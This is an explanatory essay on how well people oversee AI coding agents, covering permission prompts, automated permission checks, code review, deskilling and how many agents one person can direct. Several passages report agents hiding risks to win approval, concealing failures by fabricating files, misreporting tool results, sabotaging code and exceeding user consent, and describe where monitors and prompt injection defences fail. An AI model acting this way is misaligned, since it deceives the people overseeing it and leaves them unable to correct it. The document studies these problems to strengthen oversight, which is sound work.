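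An average risk can also be misleading. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 prompts are harmless, and the other ten are commands that delete data, each with a one in ten chance of causing the $2,000 loss. The average risk is still one in 1,000, but at a detection rate of 13.6%, reading is worth $27.20 for each of the ten and nothing for the rest. It is therefore a mistake to skip every prompt because the average check doesn't pay, or to read them all with equal care. To avoid both mistakes, the director must be able to recognize the risky prompts without reading every prompt, or have something else pick them out.

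A director learns how often agents go wrong partly by checking their work. If the director has approved work for a month without reading it, the estimate of one in 1,000 may be out of date, especially if the agents have moved on to harder tasks.

The calculation also treats d as fixed, although rarity and inattention both lower it. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making the tool 50 times rarer reduced the number of tools found per picture by a factor of 66, because people also missed a larger share of them. A director who reads less also knows less about the product, which lowers d further and makes the next check less worthwhile. Even if it is sensible to skip each check, the director can end up understanding the product too poorly to check it.

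### Does skill fade when a machine does the work?

Bainbridge described this decline long before AI agents, in plants where automatic controls ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once an expert may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less often people use it. Yet operators take over when the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual.

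Even an operator whose skills are intact needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. The database agent in the payments product hides problems in a similar way when it corrects its own script after every failed step. The move appears to be going well, and the director learns that it has needed 40 corrections only when the agent gets stuck on the 41st.

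Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for deciding which of its answers to accept. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task". A director is in the same position when they let an agent set fraud limits because no person could weigh so many transactions. They can judge only whether the limits look acceptable.

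Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the automated process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. *Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and from cases like this one, so it doesn't settle how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The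 share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3% in the later period, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection in the later period both with and without the AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

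It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a lapse of attention, and it might disappear quickly if the AI were removed entirely.

A Norwegian trial offers some support for this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

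| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. However, the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

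The evidence on doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. The review treats that study as an early signal because it had no control group.

The doctors in these studies all had some skill before the AI arrived, but Bainbridge worried more about people who never acquire it. She thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a version of this worry for Anthropic in 2026, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who had the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code that used it. On average,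 they were not significantly faster either. But some ways of using the assistant harmed learning much less, especially when developers kept thinking about the problem themselves.

A director needs to be able to read and debug code to review an agent's work, so this result bears directly on oversight. But it covers a short period of learning and can't show what happens over years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI assistance can improve people's performance while they use it, but their later unaided ability stays flat or falls. Much depends on how they interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of how people use AI can't settle the question, because they show people using skills but not whether they are gaining or losing them.

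Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. Some said they were learning new skills with it, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports, and the survey did not test what the developers could do without AI. People are also poorly placed to check work they could not previously do themselves. Choudhuri notes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developer.

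### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these worries into an argument that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Testing an agent beforehand and reading its finished output will not catch every error, they argue, so somebody has to watch it while it works. Watching well requires attention, knowledge of the subject and a willingness to doubt. Long use of AI weakens all three, and today's agents add to the problem by producing more than anyone can read and repeatedly asking for approval. The person is then least able to step in at the moments when stepping in is most important.

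Some parts of this argument have better support than others. In flight simulators and clinics, researchers have measured people paying less attention to reliable systems and missing rare faults. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is mixed, as the two colonoscopy studies show. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI rather than supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reports from developers who find supervising agents dull and tiring are more relevant, but they describe experience and don't count errors. The slogan is a hypothesis with good reasons behind it, but nobody has yet followed a group of directors for a year and tested whether they catch fewer faults at the end.

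Their most original claim is that careless approval could change the agents as well as the people. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired director approves quickly, especially if the explanation reads well. If training treats that approval as a sign of good work, it rewards whatever made the approval easy, such as confident summaries and plans simple enough to skim. The next version is then easier to approve without thinking, which makes its overseers even more careless.

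This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 10 in every 100 of an agent's plans are bad, and the agent can present its plans in two styles. Detailed plans list the risks, and the director approves 95% of the good ones and half of the bad ones. Smooth plans leave the risks out, and the director approves 99% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones.

| Style | Good plans approved (of 90) | Bad plans approved (of 10) | Approval rate |
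|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5% |
| Smooth | 89.1 | 9 | 98.1% |

Training that rewards approval will favour the smooth style. More than half of that style's advantage comes from bad plans that the director would otherwise have stopped. The company's own figures would show users becoming happier with the product.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and don't report an experiment in which it occurred. They do have evidence for one part of it. People prefer and trust chatbots that side with them more often than a human judge would, even though this can weaken their judgement. They also warn of a worse version, in which an agent learns which problems its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confines its failures to those. Other research they cite has found agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files, but it hasn't shown that careless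 approvals taught them to do so.

The strength of the loop would depend on what else goes into training. If a company also trains an agent on whether its code runs and passes tests, the training rewards working code even if the user would approve anything, but it doesn't protect against silent defects in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues think that replacing human ratings with ratings from AI models, which might seem to break the loop, further weakens the idea that human feedback can keep correcting these systems.

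One objection is that people will adapt. On this view, the effects on thinking are real but modest and will shrink with experience, as they did when people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. A company that treats today's findings as permanent would then be designing for a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents differ from those earlier tools. Someone using a search engine judges web pages, while someone using an agent has to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way, which is much harder to keep track of. They add that reports of people struggling to stay attentive are increasing. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust, and that some improvements make oversight harder. They cite research in which better reasoning made models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done.

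The comparison with search engines is the best part of this reply. The growing number of complaints shows that people are having trouble now, which people who raise the objection already accept. The argument about speed is plausible, but it depends on people having to relearn how to supervise each new generation of agents, and some of what they learn may carry over. There is also some evidence that people adapt. People in Bagheri's data became more efficient at monitoring with practice, and the Norwegian doctors performed about as well after giving up AI as before they had it.

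Whether directors adapt probably depends on whether they learn of their mistakes, as it did for the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People who use a search engine usually find out when it has misled them, for example when a restaurant it listed as open turns out to be closed. The director of the payments product may not hear about the skipped yen payments until a shop in Osaka complains, and by then may have accepted several months of clean reports.

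## Do people catch what is wrong when they approve or review agents' work?

A director can catch a fault by reading an agent's permission prompt before answering it, or by reviewing the agent's finished work. In 2026, researchers tested both kinds of check by planting faults, and people missed most of the faults in each. In another experiment, where the prompts were few and in plain language, people stopped more than half of the actions that nobody had asked for.

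### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how people answer permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

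Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. At this catch rate, reading every prompt was not worthwhile in the earlier example. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like habit or fatigue, but part of it may be because testers who click "allow" without reading reach their 50th prompt sooner.

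In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but the careful director in the earlier example had the same approval rate.

Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written rules that allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules cover any Python script, which could do almost anything.

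Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle agents' approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered this part of the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, they probably overstate how careful people are. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the prompts off, said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

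About three quarters of the practitioners also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, since attention is limited and most of the risk lies in a few prompts. But anyone who did this should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command, and most of Anthropic's testers did not, so people may notice less than they think when they skim.

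People may also behave differently in a test. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers worked in one, with no project of their own to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how often people would catch such a command at work. But knowing they were being evaluated probably made the testers more careful.

Even careful reading has limits, because a prompt usually shows a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py", where approval authorizes whatever code the script contains. The director who allowed a long clean-up command without reading the folder name could have read it in the prompt, but a director shown this one would have to open the script to see what it does. Many real prompts are therefore harder to judge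 than the one in the study, though this limit does not explain the testers' low score, since their command was clearly dangerous.

### Telling dangerous commands from harmless ones

Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch as many dangerous commands as the testers did. To know whether people can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, we also need to know how often they refuse the harmless ones. Signal detection theory combines the two rates, and Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

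In this theory, every prompt gives the reader some impression of danger, and the reader refuses if the impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. Dangerous commands make a stronger impression on average than safe ones, but the impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a d′ of zero cannot distinguish the two kinds of command at all. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends looking at the criterion as well, because two people who perform equally well with an AI system may demand different amounts of evidence.

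Sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of dangerous commands refused) − z(share of harmless commands refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. For the testers, z(13.6%) is −1.10. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, z(3%) is −1.88, and d′ is about 0.8. Late in a session, when they caught only 5% of dangerous commands, the same calculation gives about 0.2, which is close to guessing.

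The 3% is the share of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, and the testers may have behaved differently. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless commands, and about 0.2 if they refused 10%. Some of the ordinary users' refusals must also have been justified, so they refuse slightly less than 3% of harmless commands.

With a d′ of 0.8, people who became more suspicious would catch more dangerous commands but also refuse many more harmless ones. To catch half of the dangerous commands, they would have to refuse about 22% of the harmless ones. To catch 89%, they would have to refuse about two thirds of the harmless ones, and the agents would get very little done.

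The drop in d′ to 0.2 is less certain than the fall in the catch rate, because testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been refusing fewer harmless commands. If the rate of those refusals had dropped from 3% to about 0.8%, their d′ would still have been 0.8, and they would only have become more willing to click "allow". They let more dangerous commands through either way, but people need a rest or a clearer prompt if they can no longer tell which commands are dangerous, and a reason to stop if they can tell and click "allow" anyway.

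The same figures would also result if 11% of the testers read every prompt and recognized every danger, while the rest read nothing and refused 3% of prompts at random. Because each person saw only one dangerous command, the results cannot show whether the testers were split this way or were all slightly attentive. A director who believes they are among the careful 11% has no easy way to check.

### Fewer prompts, in plain language

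People can do considerably better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

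One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They did worst on an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Many people would be glad of such a call, so approving it may not have been a mistake. Excluding that call, the group blocked about two thirds of the excessive actions, but 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages.

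These people probably did better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and supervising the assistant was the whole job, whereas the testers were trying to write code. Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, and people find things more easily when they are common, as Wolfe and colleagues found with tools in cluttered pictures. A director who sees one bad request in 1,000 should expect to catch less than 59.6% of them, even if every prompt is clear.

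Cutting the number of prompts did not by itself help people catch actions that went too far. For another group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first, allowed eight, and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in this group still approved almost half of those seven. They blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts, though the difference could be chance.

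### Handing the prompts to an automated check

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which an automated permission check replaces the prompts that ask users for approval. The company made this the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes later versions that start in auto mode on every plan.

The check skips actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also skips edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a separate AI model. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. People have no such protection, and the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were easiest to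 mislead in conversation.

The model works in two stages. A quick filter, set to be overcautious, flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about what the filter flagged. In 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

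Anthropic ran the check on the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of these commands (89%), and the share it blocked did not fall as sessions got longer. The published counts are enough to calculate how often the testers and the check agreed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
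| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the check stopped alone (89.0%).

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had been equally good at catching both, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of six. So the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less alarming than others. This overlap made the testers less useful as second reviewers, who help most when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

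This calculation assumes that people would read prompts the same way with the check in place. They might read less, knowing that a program had already approved the command. They might instead read more if they saw only a few prompts each day, although the people in Yan's study did no better when a model had removed the harmless prompts.

Evidence from real sessions suggests the same, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

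Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, then 63 of every million manual sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, against 72 of every million in auto mode, reversing the comparison. The figures are only suggestive without the flagging rates.

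OpenAI has built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. That is a larger share than Claude Code's users approve, but the check denied 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because users who tire of them switch to a mode without limits, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. If so, the realistic alternative to an automated check is often no check, and a program that misses one dangerous command in ten is a clear improvement.

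### What the automated check misses

Most of the evidence for the check comes from Anthropic, which makes it. Anthropic designed the study, published it to explain a change to its product, and tested the check on clearly dangerous commands, the kind it is meant to block. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and a catch rate of 13.6% leaves a lot of room for error. But the 89% figure depends on which commands the study included.

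The check does worse on harder cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check let 17% of them (about nine) through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

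In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that focused on this sort of ambiguity. They gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling a stale job when there were similar jobs nearby that the agent had no permission to touch. An earlier version of auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones, so it was no more likely to stop an unauthorized action than an authorized one. Its d′ on this test was about zero. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases at the edge of what the user had permitted.

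A director has an advantage over an automated check when the relevant facts aren't written down. Suppose the director of the payments product tells the database agent to remove the old transaction tables. Two of them look abandoned, but the company's accountant uses one every quarter. A program can flag the deletion as risky, but it cannot identify the table that matters unless somebody has recorded the accountant's habits. The director knows which table the accountant uses and would catch the mistake if they read the approval prompt. However, they may not read it, which is the problem the automated check was meant to solve.

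In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, which cause fatigue, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the check.

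Willison wants more independent confirmation. He cannot see how any version of auto mode would stop a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running a project's tests. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which for the payments product means withholding the keys to live accounts.

Neither company presents its check as sufficient. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's check "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

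Human review is worth recommending if the stakes are high enough, even though people in the study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Under the earlier assumptions, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and reading each prompt costs $0.83. A person who reads as the testers did would stop six more of every 1,053 harmful commands than the check alone. Reading a prompt is therefore worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than about $146,000. Very few of the director's prompts put that much at risk, but the Sunday night switch to the new database does. The director can also prepare for that switch, ask what the command will do and read it before getting tired.

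Most of the 910 approvals in Anthropic's study fail the test for a real decision, because the testers approved something clearly bad. If a program handles such approvals instead, directors lose formal authority that they were hardly using. They lose more when the right answer depends on something only they know, since they no longer see a prompt that could remind them of it.

### Reviewing finished work

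If directors stop answering prompts, more depends on their review of the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's code. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a visible failure that the built-in tests reported in two, and contained a silent defect that the tests missed in two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not prove that the code met every requirement.

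Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The rate varied with the defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average is a poor guide to other kinds of code.

In the easiest task, which could have come from the payments product, participants asked the agent for a function that totals a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge necessarily exposed the error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

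Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the built-in tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total fixed to 28. Few of the failures came from not checking, since participants relied on the built-in tests alone in only six tasks. The most common problem was a check that didn't target the defect. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In another five, they had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

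This complicates the explanation of automation bias as a failure to look for evidence. Most of these people did look, but for evidence that would have appeared whether or not the code was right. A director does the same when they send one test refund and rely on a green tick that would have appeared either way.

Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a director "Are you sure?" before a release would therefore catch few mistakes. Asking whether they had checked more thoroughly than usual might be more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed.

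Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect and testing the code again. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, which would fit with reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily underrate its best reviewers.

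More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, plausibly because people can't learn from silent defects they never discover. Somebody could therefore direct agents for a year without getting any better at finding these errors, and practice at delegating would not replace the skill of reading code.

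A visible failure may briefly sharpen people's attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to end the effect. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

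The evidence that participants improved between the two halves of the study is firmer. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 (51%) after seeing how their solutions had done. They did not check more often in the second half, but they more often recognized what their checks revealed. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, said that learning one had failed was the reason for checking more thoroughly. Everyone saw their results, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The gain is consistent with the effect of feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

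The tasks were short and had no consequences, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. People reviewing software they have to maintain may do better, but they also face far more code. Evidence from real projects is indirect. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which proposed changes written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than changes written by people alone, and were accepted sooner. The reviewers may have been careless, or the changes may have been simpler. People appear to do even worse when an agent sabotages the work. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of the more than 100 developers failed to detect the sabotage.

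Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were at least warned that the tests were incomplete. The director of the payments product has to think of the yen payments unprompted, while four other windows need attention.

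## How many agents can one person direct?

The director of the payments product runs five agents, so any time spent on one of them is time taken from the other four. Robotics researchers met the same problem when they wanted one person to control several search robots. They called the number of machines that one person can keep usefully at work the fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, calculated it as

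fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a machine keeps making progress after an instruction, before it stops or receives a new one. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the machine each time. A car needs its driver's attention almost all the time it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

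Suppose each agent in the payments product works for 20 minutes before it needs the director, who then spends four minutes on it. If the agent is idle during those four minutes, its activity time is 20 minutes and the fan-out is 5. If it keeps working, its activity time is 24 minutes and the fan-out is 6.

A second version of the formula uses neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, add neglect time to interaction time and divide the sum by interaction time. This is the same as

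fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For the payments product, 20 ÷ 4 + 1 gives 6. While one agent works alone for 20 minutes, the director can spend four minutes on each of five others. This is compatible with the answer of 5, because a director can manage six agents, but if agents stop when they need attention, only five are working at any moment.

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in races where people guided simulated robots through a maze to find targets. Each person had 18 robots available. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the averages rose to 1.8 and 9.1. So the number of machines a person can handle depends on the machines and on the difficulty of the task.

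People also stepped in sooner than the robots needed, either because they saw trouble ahead or because they did not trust a robot to get past it. Such distrust reduces the number of agents one person can direct. By the formula, if the director interrupts every agent after 10 minutes instead of 20, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5.

Interaction time can also grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which machine needs attention next, remembering what that machine was doing, working out what to do about its problem, and giving the command. The first two take longer with more machines. An interaction time of four minutes per agent may be realistic for three agents but too short for ten.

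### Agents that wait for the director

A fan-out of 6 assumes that the director never keeps an agent waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits two minutes for the director, the estimate is 20 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3 agents, so one person could direct four agents but not five.

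Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Including waiting time in the formula lowered its estimate of how many drones one person could control by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. These lapses made up 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Drones also sometimes queued while the operator dealt with another one.

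Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

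The formula counts the time an agent spends waiting as time the director spent on that agent. This is reasonable when the director is idle and hasn't noticed that the agent has stopped. It is less reasonable when the agent is queuing, because the director is then doing useful work for another agent. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

They also cite research in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent needs the director for four minutes out of every 24, so four agents keep the director busy 67% of the time and five agents 83%. This again suggests a limit of about four, even if no agent ever has to wait.

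These formulas assume that the machines are alike and independent of each other, but the payments agents are neither. The agent that writes tests depends on the refund agent's code, and a change to the database can break the nightly comparison with the bank. The director therefore has to keep track of the five jobs and how they affect each other.

### Busy agents and unread work

Fan-out counts the machines at work, whether or not anyone understands what they are doing. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. It counts as active until it gets stuck. Likewise, an agent working from a wrong assumption about how partial refunds work counts as active for the whole 20 minutes, and for much longer if its error is a silent defect.

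The easiest way to raise fan-out is to read less. Glancing at each report for one minute instead of studying it for four raises fan-out from 6 to 21. A director who approves everything immediately would therefore score highest on this measure.

Agents also write much faster than people read. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded the everyday work of 43 developers with two coding agents. Claude Code wrote a median of 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared these speeds. Reading everything one agent writes takes six to nine times as long as writing it.

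An agent doesn't write continuously, though, because it also runs commands and tests. Some of its output is hidden reasoning, which the director can't read and which made up 41% of what Codex wrote. The totals that Zhu and colleagues published allow a fairer estimate of reading time. An average request took 4.3 minutes and produced roughly 4,700 tokens. If two fifths of those were hidden, the rest would take about nine minutes to read. At that rate, a director would need about 40 minutes to read 20 minutes of an agent's work, and longer to understand it if much of it is code.

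A director who read everything would therefore have a fan-out of about 0.5, so even a single agent would spend most of its time waiting. In four minutes, the director can read about 950 words, or a tenth of what the agent wrote. A director can direct several agents only by leaving most of their work unread, so it matters a great deal which tenth they read. If they read only the agent's summary, they will learn only about the problems it mentions.

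People can produce good work with an agent without fully understanding it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices using coding agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts using them, but understood it less well. Participants understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so asking agents for simple code may let a director learn more in the same amount of time.

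### What a better dashboard can do

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One had sometimes spread small, separate jobs over 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. Some didn't notice that an agent was waiting for an answer until they returned to its window, the same lapse that hurt the drone operators' performance most. Another participant found that reconciling agents' overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

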